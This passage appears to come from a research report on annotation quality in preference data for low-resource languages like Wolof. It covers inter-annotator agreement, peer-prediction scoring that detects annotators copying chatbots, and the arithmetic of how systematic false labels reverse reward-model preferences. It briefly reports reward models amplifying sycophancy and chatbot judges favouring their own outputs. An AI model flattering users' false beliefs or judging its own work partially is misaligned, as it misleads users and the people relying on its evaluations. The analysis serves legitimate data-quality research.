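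The annotators on these projects did much better than chance. For an earlier English dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after the same two steps, and 0.878 after the team also removed ties. The rule about gaps removed about 10% of comparisons, but would have removed 72% if three annotators had answered at random. A buyer should therefore ask for the raw kappa and the share of comparisons discarded, as well as the final kappa.

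Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that kappa for helpfulness ratings in a related dataset rose from 0.465 to 0.791, and that the project excluded about half of all annotations. The improvement came partly from clearer guidelines and partly from removing the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others, a step that would have removed the honest annotator's work in the Wolof example.

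Dropping disputed comparisons can be sensible, since many have no clear winner. But if three of five annotators copied the same chatbot, the filter would keep their identical judgements and discard the two honest ones wherever they differed. Nothing in *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that this happened, but a buyer would see a high kappa whether the annotators had copied or judged honestly.

A pooled figure can also hide a problem in one language. Indonesian made up 2.1% of the multilingual comparisons, or about 170, so even very poor Indonesian labels would barely change the overall kappa.

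### Two vendors with different habits

Scale AI supplied the annotators for the English and coding parts of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and a company called Translated supplied those for the multilingual part. Scale's annotators most often called one answer "better", so their preference scores had two peaks, near −2 and 2. Translated's annotators more often called an answer only "slightly better", so the multilingual scores had a single peak near zero.

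Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Scale may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when users may have asked simpler questions in other languages.

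Neither explanation fits all the data by itself. Scale also supplied the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the preferences have a single peak, as in the multilingual part. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, but the preferences collected for them have two peaks. The vendor's instructions and the type of task may both have mattered.

The difference also affects kappa, because cautious annotators would rarely be far apart even by chance, so a disagreement of a given size lowers their kappa more. A rough calculation from the published spreads gives a kappa of about 0.85, instead of 0.896, for annotators who disagreed as much as those on the general English part but used the narrower range of the multilingual part. That is almost exactly the multilingual figure, so the lower kappa is weak evidence that the multilingual annotators were less careful.

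### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction, which economists introduced in 2005, pays annotators according to how well their answers predict other people's. In the version that Zhang and colleagues build on, an annotator gains when they agree with a colleague on the same comparison and loses when their answers to two different comparisons match:

Score = agreement on the same comparison − agreement on different comparisons

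The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the popular answer. If 5% of messages are toxic, an annotator who marks everything "not toxic" will agree with an accurate colleague 95% of the time. But the two annotators' answers to different messages will also match 95% of the time, so the score is zero.

Annotators with no shortcut in common earn most by reporting what they really think, but a shared chatbot undermines this incentive. In the Wolof example, answers to different comparisons match half the time, so the two copiers score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with each other, and the honest annotator scores 0.605 − 0.5 = 0.105 with each of them. On average, each copier would earn 0.30 and the honest annotator 0.11.

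### Conditioning on the chatbot's own answer

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to measure only the agreement that a chatbot can't explain. The buyer has a chatbot judge the comparisons and sorts them into groups by its answer, z. The buyer then calculates the peer-prediction score within each group and averages the results, weighted by the size of the group:

Score = Σ P(z) × [agreement on the same comparison, given z − agreement on different comparisons, given z]

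An annotator who copies that chatbot chooses A for every comparison in the group where the chatbot chose A. Their answers match a colleague's as often on different comparisons as on the same one, so they score zero. Two honest annotators who both notice a mistake by the chatbot will agree on that comparison, so they score above zero.

The method needs two strong assumptions to guarantee that annotators gain nothing from any form of cheating. Once the buyer knows its own chatbot's answer, a cheat's chatbot answer must reveal almost nothing more about the truth or about other cheats' answers. A weaker assumption is enough against annotators who copy or guess on some items without first forming their own opinion. Given the buyer's chatbot answer, two honest annotators' choices must be more closely related than those of two cheats, or of a cheat and an honest annotator.

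Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on toxicity labels and 10,461 preference comparisons, using five language models. The strong assumptions generally failed because separate answers from the same model remained related. The weaker assumption generally held when the buyer and the cheat used the same model.

The team then replaced some real annotators with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common label. For the preference data, the table shows each method's AUROC, here the chance that a real annotator scores higher than a cheat.

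| Method | Average AUROC | AUROC in unfavourable mixes (lowest tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary peer prediction | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Conditioned on GPT-4's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The other methods did worse than guessing in some mixes of cheats, while the conditioned score did much better. It was still wrong about one pair in seven on average, perhaps partly because some of the real annotators were careless or dishonest. Dawid-Skene worked well when few annotators copied a chatbot or when the copiers used different ones, because their answers then differed from the majority's. If the buyer doesn't know which chatbot annotators use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score for several chatbots and taking the lowest.

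### In a pool of three

These trials involved large pools in which at most a fifth of the annotators copied a chatbot, but in a pool of three, a single copier makes up a third of the annotators.

The method should still work with two honest annotators and one who copies a chatbot. If the honest annotators are right 85% of the time and the chatbot 65%, the two honest annotators agree on 74.5% of comparisons. When comparisons are grouped by the chatbot's answer, the honest annotators' answers to different comparisons in the same group match 52.2% of the time. Their score together is the difference between these rates, 0.22. Each scores zero with the copier, so the honest annotators average 0.11 and the copier averages zero. A few hundred shared comparisons would probably be enough to distinguish the copier from the honest annotators.

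With one honest annotator and two who copy a chatbot's answers, all three score zero. The honest annotator sees the chatbot's mistakes, but nobody else in the pool confirms them.

The buyer could instead count how often each annotator matches the chatbot. In this example, the copiers match it every time and the honest annotator matches it 60.5% of the time. This would expose the copying if the buyer picked the right chatbot and it gave the same answers again. The count becomes less useful as chatbots become more accurate. If an honest annotator and a chatbot are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, they will match on 90.5% of comparisons. A copier who changed one answer in ten would match the chatbot about as often.

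Gold questions from a trusted Wolof reader outside the pool would separate the honest annotator from the copiers without requiring any assumptions about the chatbot. If everyone keeps their usual accuracy, the honest annotator will outscore the copiers about 90% of the time on 20 questions and 99% on 50.

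## Experiments on what a model learns from a dominant annotator

Even in a pool with two or more annotators, one person may produce most of the labels, and a model trained on those labels can learn that person's habits along with the task. The clearest demonstrations come from English datasets in which annotators wrote the questions, because writing a question reveals far more of an annotator's habits than choosing between A and B.

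### Three tests on three datasets

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) used three datasets that recorded who wrote each item. For MNLI, annotators read a sentence and wrote others that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions based on a scientific fact, and for CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions linking everyday concepts. The most productive annotator in each dataset wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, 17% of CommonsenseQA and 10% of MNLI.

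The team trained BERT, a language model that was strong at the time, on each dataset and ran three tests.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without annotator identifiers | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with annotator identifiers | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Recognising top annotators (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.80 for the most productive | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
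| Change in accuracy on five groups of new annotators, in points | −12.4 to −23.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

In the first test, the team added the writer's identifier to every item. An identifier contains nothing about science or common sense, so it can help only if the writer's habits correlate with the right answers. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

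Models don't normally see annotator identifiers, so the next experiment tested whether BERT could identify an item's writer from the text alone. For each item, BERT predicted which of the five most productive annotators had written it, or whether someone else had. It did this well for CommonsenseQA and badly for MNLI.

The last test used an annotator-disjoint split, in which nobody who wrote training items also wrote test items. The team removed five people at a time from the training data and tested the model on their items. It compared each result with a random split of the same size, so less training data can't explain the losses. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by a large amount for all five groups. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but it is hard to attribute all five falls to chance.

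To check whether new annotators simply write harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most productive annotators in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's items into the training data, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the rest of the person's items rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions were simply harder, a few examples of the same person's writing should not have helped so much. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI, which has far more items, spread more evenly across annotators.

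### Guessing the answer without watching the video

A year later, *What Gives the Answer Away?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar effect in TVQA, a set of 152,545 multiple-choice questions about clips from television series. A language model given the questions and the five possible answers, but no video, chose correctly 48.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

To see whether the clues came from individual writers, the team trained a separate model on 1,980 questions from each of the ten most prolific annotators. These models mostly did worse on other people's questions than on new questions by the same person. The team then trained models on nine annotators' questions and tested them on the tenth's. Accuracy was 50.6% when all ten annotators appeared in both training and test data. When one was left out of training, accuracy on that person's questions was 1.7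 to 20.6 points lower for nine of the annotators and 23.2 points higher for the other.

Some of these drops in accuracy have little to do with unfamiliar habits. After the largest drop, accuracy was 30.0% for annotator w313, but a model trained only on w313's questions had scored 24.6%. This person evidently wrote questions whose answers were hard to guess. Such differences in difficulty should roughly cancel out over all ten annotators, and the average drop is about 8 points. Yang and colleagues recommend annotator-disjoint splits wherever possible, as Geva and colleagues did earlier.

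### Annotators who save effort

People's habits may matter more when they come from saving effort. For *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022), 73 workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. The team recorded their time and keystrokes and measured six habits:

- spending little time on a question
- writing very little
- listing the correct answer first
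- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same wording across questions
- copying from the passage

None of these broke the project's rules. Forty-nine workers also completed tests of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and those with stronger habits tended to do worse.

Models that saw only part of the material, such as the passage without the question, generally did better on questions by these workers. The team also ranked workers by the strength of each habit and by a combined measure, trained models on questions from the top third of each ranking, and tested them on the other workers' questions. These models averaged 85.1%, compared with 87.5% for models trained on randomly chosen workers. The biggest gap, 3.5 points, was for the combined measure.

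Models trained on a random mixture of everyone's questions also averaged 87.5%, so testing on new people did not by itself lower scores in this dataset. Scores fell only when the training data came from workers who saved effort. Even then, the training data may not have caused the drop, because the test questions came from more careful workers and may have been harder.

### From writing questions to rating texts

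Preference annotators leave traces of themselves in the prompts and reasons they write, but not in the answers they judge, which chatbots wrote. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tried to identify which of four people wrote an explanation of a judgement about two sentences. After they reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, their classifier was right 56.5% of the time from one explanation and 96.4% from groups of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on an annotator's reasons as well as her choices could therefore learn to recognise her.

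Ratings alone also contain personal patterns. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 Americans had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They gave the model the kind of scoring layer that reward models use. Adding annotator identifiers greatly improved its predictions of how people in the training data rated new texts. Neither identifiers nor details of age, gender, race and education helped it predict the ratings of people absent from that data.

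Those details had slightly improved predictions for familiar people, but mainly for those whose combination of details was unique. The model was apparently using the combination to identify the person. Geva and colleagues found that knowing the annotator helps BERT, and these results extend that finding to a much larger model and to people who only rate texts.

### Reward models show smaller effects

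Results for preference labels are less dramatic. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared familiar and new annotators in PRISM and in a set of judgements about Reddit post summaries. The table shows how often ordinary reward models, which aren't given the annotator's identity, predicted the human choice.

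| Preference data | Familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comparisons | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| PRISM (1,287 people) | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| Reddit summaries (40 people) | 67.8% | 67.8% |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired all its annotators, including the new ones, through one process that favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels might do worse with people who hadn't passed that screening.

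Cai and colleagues also tested reward models that adapt to each annotator. The best of these, their own method, reached about 65% on PRISM and 70% on the Reddit data, only one or two points above the ordinary model. The Reddit score may not have much room to improve, since the annotators agreed with each other only 72% of the time, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

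The most direct test of personal effects appeared in November 2026. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, gave each annotator u a separate scoring rule:

Score = e · (s + dᵤ)

Here e is the list of numbers the reward model uses to represent an answer, s is a list of weights shared by all annotators, and dᵤ is how annotator u's weights differ from s. When the team set every dᵤ to zero after training, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point for 200 English-speaking annotators in Community Alignment. The shared weights worked equally well on people outside the training data, and the team found no reliable personal effect in PRISM either.

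To test whether the method was too weak to find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users. Accuracy rose from 54%, close to guessing, to 83%. The method can evidently find strong personal preferences, though it could still miss weaker ones.

Personal differences may also disappear when people choose between answers instead of scoring them, since someone who gives every answer ten extra points still prefers the same one. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted predicted scores in PRISM for how generously each person used the 0–100 scale and how widely they spread their scores. This cut the error in the predicted scores by 8.6%, but the share of answer pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%.

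People's choices are also unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who judged the same pairs again after three days preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If each choice independently matches a person's settled preference with the same probability, that probability would be 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of these people's preferences would then predict only 80% of their choices.

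No single annotator dominated the data in any of these reward-model experiments. Cai and colleagues used at most 150 training comparisons from each Reddit annotator, and the 200 people in the Community Alignment test had a median of 225 each. With so many people, individual habits largely cancel out. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's English data, but even that dataset could have an effective number of annotators of about 30. The small gaps in the table are therefore poor evidence about a Wolof dataset in which one person supplied most of the labels.

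### When there is nobody to hold out

Suppose five people label different comparisons and one of them does 60% of the work. She would disagree with the other four on 30% of comparisons, always preferring the more formal answer, while they agree with each other on everything. With a random split, a reward model that has learned her preferences perfectly will match all of her test labels and 70% of the others:

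0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

A model that has learned what the other four prefer would score only 82% on the same test. The developer would therefore choose the first model, although four of the five annotators disagree with it on 30% of comparisons. Testing only on those four annotators' labels would reveal the problem, because the first model would score 70% and the second 100%.

An annotator-disjoint split gets harder to arrange as the pool shrinks. Holding out the dominant annotator in this example removes 60% of the training data. With two annotators, the developer can train on each one's labels and test on the other's, but can't tell from a low score whose preferences are unusual.

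With one annotator, as for Zulu and Sindhi in Aya, the split is impossible. If Wolof had only one annotator, the same reward model would score 100%, and without other labels the developer could not discover that Wolof speakers in general agree with it only 70% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, because the model may exploit quirks of the labelling process.

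Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier personalised reward model put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected answer but not around the chosen ones. The model could score about 98% on held-out comparisons by detecting the brackets. After the team fixed the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%.

The cheapest remedy is a test set labelled by an outside reader. Judging 200 comparisons would estimate agreement to within six or seven percentage points, enough to distinguish 70% from 90%. The reader must work without a chatbot. If two annotators copy the same chatbot, a model trained on the first annotator's labels will predict the second's almost perfectly, so an annotator-disjoint split will make the labels look excellent.

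### Taste, dialect or a tool

Low agreement with an outside reader still doesn't show what the model has learned. An annotator may have a legitimate taste, such as a preference for short answers. She may favour her home town's dialect or the formal register she learned at school. Her choices may also show the influence of a translation tool or chatbot. A developer might want to keep her taste, balance her dialect with other speakers', and discard labels that came from a tool.

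Before looking for any of these, it is worth checking that she has a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest testing this by repeating items, rewording the question and changing the order of the answers. In data they examined, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But consistency alone doesn't identify the cause, because an annotator who copies a chatbot and one who takes "natural Wolof" to mean schoolbook Wolof will both answer consistently.

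Other experiments could distinguish between the three causes, but nobody appears to have run them on preference data from a small language. The table lists the result each cause would probably produce.

| Experiment | Personal taste | Dialect or register | Imprint of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat comparisons under supervision, without devices | Same choices | Same choices | Choices change |
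| Offer the same answer in two dialects | No steady preference | Steady preference for one | Depends on the tool |
| Add a second speaker from the same community | May disagree | Usually agrees | Agrees if both use the tool |
| Compare answers that differ in Wolof but translate identically | Steady preference if style matters to her | Steady preference | Near-random choices if she reads only translations |

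The supervised session is the most useful of these for a pool with one annotator, but it needs enough comparisons to allow for ordinary inconsistency. If honest people repeat only 68% of their choices, a few changed answers are not evidence of shortcuts or fraud. The developer should instead look for a change in one direction, such as a sudden preference for idiomatic answers.

A developer could also directly measure how a tool affects a model trained on its labels. *EditScore* (2025), a paper on image editing, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label the same data and trained a reward model on each set of labels. Only the labeller differed, so any consistent difference between the two reward models would come from the labeller. GPT-5 labelled more accurately, but training an image editor with the GPT-4.1-based reward model gave better results, apparently because that model's scores were more spread out.

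For Wolof, the developer could have several chatbots label the annotator's comparisons, then train a reward model on each chatbot's labels and see whether any of these models makes the same mistakes as the one trained on her labels. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. The developer could first test the method's sensitivity by replacing a known share of an honest annotator's labels with a chatbot's and checking whether the method detects them.

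## How false labels change what a reward model learns

When some labels come from a shortcut, a reward model learns a blend of honest and false preferences. We can calculate from the training formulas how many false labels would weaken a preference and how many would reverse it. We mostly have to guess which responses a particular shortcut favours, because nobody appears to have measured this in small-language preference data.

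### From labels to rewards

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The reward model's predicted probability that an annotator will prefer response A to response B is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability.

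During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the penalty for each label as

Loss = −log P(annotator prefers the chosen answer)

If annotators choose A in a share p of many labels on the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the formula's probability equals p. The fitted gap is then

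r(A) − r(B) = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Developers often have only one label per pair and rely on the model to generalise from similar pairs, so real gaps only approximate this.

DPO uses the same loss, but the chatbot's own probabilities supply the reward:

Reward of an answer = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

The full formula has another term, which is the same for both answers and cancels out. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its original behaviour. Because DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, false labels distort its implicit rewards just as they distort a reward model's scores.

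Neither method treats a surprising label as a probable mistake. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives more weight to examples where the model's ranking disagrees with the label. If the model scores A 1.39 higher than B, a label for B gets four times the weight of a label for A.

### Random clicking weakens a preference

Suppose honest annotators prefer A 80% of the time, and a share e of the labels comes from a shortcut. The reward model is trained on the mixture:

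Observed rate = (1 − e) × honest rate + e × shortcut rate

An annotator who clicks at random picks A half the time. If honest annotators pick A 80% of the time and 40% of the labels are random (e = 0.4), the observed rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still has the higher reward, and would keep it as long as any honest labels remained.

Some researchers describe random errors as reversed labels instead. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses a formula in which each label has the same chance of being reversed, and notes that the data can reveal this chance only if it is below one half. Random clicking always meets that condition, because only half of those clicks are wrong. Clicking at random on 40% of comparisons has the same effect as reversing 20% of honest labels.

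With random clicking, the developer would still need nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure that annotators prefer A. Random clicking also shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones. If honest annotators prefer A 95% of the time, the reward gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21, so the reward model underestimates how much worse a serious fault is than a slight one.

Simulations suggest that rankings can stay accurate when a large share of the judgements are random. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), a Bradley-Terry ranking stayed close to the best achievable when coin tosses replaced 30% of the judgements, or up to 40% if the remaining judgements were fairly consistent. When the genuine judgements were very noisy, the ranking missed its accuracy target anyway.

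### Errors that lean one way can reverse it

Now suppose the shortcut picks A only 10% of the time on these pairs, perhaps because A's advantage is its natural wording and the shortcut favours the other answer. With e at 0.4, the observed rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%, so the labels show almost no preference for A.

| Share of labels from the shortcut | Labels for A, random clicking | Reward gap, random clicking | Labels for A, systematic error | Reward gap, systematic error |
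|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 68% | 0.75 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 60% | 62% | 0.49 | 38% | −0.49 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 10% | −2.20 |

The preference reverses once the observed rate falls below 50%, which happens when

e > (honest rate − 0.5) ÷ (honest rate − shortcut rate)

If honest annotators prefer A 80% of the time and the shortcut picks A 10% of the time, the preference reverses once false labels exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, of all labels. The threshold is lower for weaker preferences, falling to 20% if honest annotators prefer A only 60% of the time. With the original 80% preference, it rises to 75% if the shortcut picks A 40% of the time. A shortcut that picks A at least half the time can never reverse the preference.

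One prolific annotator can supply enough false labels to reverse a preference. In the earlier example of five annotators, one did 60% of the work. If she uses this shortcut, A gets only 38% of the labels, although the other four annotators usually prefer it. Capping her share at 40% would barely preserve the preference. The result depends on her share of this kind of comparison, and someone who supplies 20% of a whole dataset could still have labelled most of its customer-service questions.

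The reward model can't allow for false labels because it isn't told who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks answers by how often each one beats the others on average. Random clicking moves all these averages proportionally towards 50%, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but systematic errors can change it. They also point out that this way of ranking gives annotators who want to influence the model a reason to misreport their preferences.

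Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't help. If honest and false labels together favour A, the correct answer, 38% of the time, most of a sample of 25 labels will favour A by luck about 11% of the time. With 100 labels the chance is below 1%, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same calculation for annotators whose judgement changes under stress. The average error is the same whether annotators err independently or together, but shared conditions reduce the amount of independent evidence. By their formula, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much evidence as 48 independent annotators. They chose these numbers as an illustration and say that nobody has measured the real ones.

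The strength of each preference also matters when a model learns from many pairs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, answers that agree with a user's false belief earn a higher average reward when the average of log(p ÷ (1 − p)) is positive, where p is the probability that the agreeing answer is preferred. The same reasoning applies to stilted Wolof. Suppose stilted answers win 56% of the labels on nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% on the tenth. They win 51% of all labels, yet the idiomatic answers earn the higher average reward. A few comparisons where the bad Wolof is obvious to everyone might therefore offset many slightly biased ones.

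A developer who records annotator codes could give each person a separate multiplier for the reward gap. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes such models, in which the multiplier is positive for a reliable annotator, zero for a random one and negative for one who systematically chooses the worse answer. But reversing the sign of every multiplier and every score fits the data equally well, so the developer needs a reason from outside the data to decide which annotators are right. If two of three annotators copy the same chatbot, the model could easily assign the negative multiplier to the honest one.

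Honest annotators' inconsistency can also bias ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The 80% in these examples is therefore a simplification even for annotators who take no shortcuts.

### What a translation hides

Translation can hide other flaws besides the clumsy wording in the phone-credit example. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that recent models handle misspelt or otherwise messy text far better than older ones. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) gives examples of grammatical errors in English that did not affect the Chinese translation. Politeness can also disappear. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) explains that Japanese verb forms express respect and social distance. English grammar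 has no equivalent, so a courteous answer and an overfamiliar one might look the same in translation.

If two answers differ only in idiom, their translations may be almost identical, and the annotator will choose more or less at random. This shrinks the reward for good Wolof, as random clicking does. The labels systematically favour the clumsier answer only when it also has some visible attraction, such as the extra detail in the stilted answer about phone credit. This follows from the formula, but it is unknown how often clumsier answers have such attractions in real Wolof comparisons.

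Tests with chatbot judges give some idea of how much translation can matter. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four chatbots rate machine translations involving African languages. The chatbots' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.24 to 0.33 when they translated each text into English before rating it, and at 0.37 to 0.42 when the prompt instead gave them the role of an evaluator for the language. These correlations don't show the direction of the errors.

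*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) offers evidence from Zulu that translation can skew labels in one direction. A chatbot scored the same Zulu answers in the original and in English translation. It rated the translations as more supportive of limiting people's rights and gave them more extreme scores. Human annotators who read translations may behave differently from chatbots, but they would also be judging a changed text.

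### What a copied chatbot prefers

An annotator who copies a chatbot passes on its biases. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured one such bias in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. They took human-written texts in 30 languages and made a second version of each by machine-translating it into another language and back. GPT-4o then chose the better version of each text twice, with the order swapped. Among the pairs where it made the same choice both times, it favoured the machine version much more often in low-resource languages than in larger ones.

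The team suspects that chatbots favour text that they represent internally in much the same way as English, and text whose next words are easy to predict. Both features were associated with GPT-4o's choices but may not have caused them. If a chatbot judging Wolof has the same bias, labels copied from it would reward the translated-sounding answer. Those labels would then have a similar effect to the systematic error in the table, although the shortcut rate might be far from 10%.

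Like GPT-4, other chatbots tend to favour their own answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts, translate them and grade all three models' translations. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first. The effect was strongest in low-resource languages such as Bemba and Aymara, where each model relied on a narrow set of phrases. Writing the texts gave each model a second advantage, but the team also found self-preference in grading alone.

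Newer models used as judges still favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, including the Qwen models, whose own answers were the weakest. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour other models from the same family. Some of this bias may not depend on recognising text from a related model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses the possibility that judges simply favour text that is predictable to them.

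The effect of self-preference on a Wolof dataset would depend on where the answers come from. If one answer comes from the annotator's chatbot and the other from a different model, labels copied from the chatbot could consistently favour its own answer. If the same model wrote both, self-preference gives neither answer an advantage, but a preference for translated-sounding text could still affect the label.

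### Machine translation as the model answer

Some projects ask annotators to write example answers, which the developer then trains the chatbot to imitate. An annotator who submits machine translation as native Wolof gives the chatbot the wrong text to imitate. If 40% of the examples were translationese and the chatbot learned to imitate them perfectly, it would write that way 40% of the time. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) reports that expert translators found translationese in more than 34% of the examples they checked from widely used training sets.

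The effect could be larger if a preference dataset labels the machine-translated answers as chosen and ordinary chatbot answers as rejected. The reward model could then learn to score translationese higher, and optimisation could raise the share of translationese above 40%.

When annotators write only the questions, the damage is less direct. Both answers respond to the same stilted question, so its style favours neither. The more likely harm is that a reward model trained on unnatural questions may score answers to real ones less accurately. This is conjecture, and the size of the effect would depend on how well the model generalises.

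### Optimisation enlarges the error

If training the chatbot against the reward model reaches the ideal solution to the standard objective, then

Odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

DPO has the same ideal solution. Suppose the chatbot starts equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.25. With only honest labels, it would write A more than 99% of the time. If 60% of the labels came from the systematic shortcut, it would write B about 88% of the time, although only 62% of the labels favoured B. A smaller β makes the change larger, and at 0.1 the chatbot would write B 99% of the time.

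Even a small labelling error can have a large effect. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a shift from 50% to 53% in annotators' choices changes the reward gap by 0.12, which more than triples the odds of the favoured answer when β is 0.1.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If a tenth of a chatbot's Wolof answers are stilted and the reward model always scores those highest, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers would return a stilted one 81% of the time.

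Shapira and colleagues tested whether amplification happens in practice. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions where a user stated a false belief, public reward models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than correct ones. As the team selected from more candidate answers, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This supports the claim that a biased reward leads to biased behaviour, though the study tested a bias towards agreeing with users rather than one towards stilted Wolof.

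Amplification also depends on how often the chatbot writes stilted answers. If it almost never writes stilted Wolof, the reward model has few such answers to select. A weak Wolof chatbot probably produces plenty of both stilted and natural answers, so it is more exposed to amplification.

Longer training can worsen results even when label errors are random. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller ones on its labels. As optimisation continued, the scores from the small models kept rising, but the score from the large model eventually fell.

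Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the improvement achievable by optimising against a reward model grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that a developer with fewer comparisons should stop optimising sooner. By this rule, cutting 5,000 comparisons to 2,000 would lower the maximum improvement by only about 6%. If the other 3,000 came from an annotator known to make systematic errors, discarding them would probably be worthwhile. The rule assumes that the remaining labels cover the same kinds of question, which might not be true of a small Wolof dataset.

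### One reward model for many languages

Developers often train one reward model for all their languages, which could either dilute an error in the Wolof labels or spread it to other languages. Suppose the model has a single setting for how much it rewards plain wording, and 99% of the relevant labels are English and 1% are Wolof. If annotators chose the plain answer in 80% of the English labels but only 38% of the Wolof ones, the overall rate is 79.6%. The Wolof error nearly vanishes, but so would any honest preference specific to Wolof. A model with entirely separate settings for Wolof would keep both the error and the preference.

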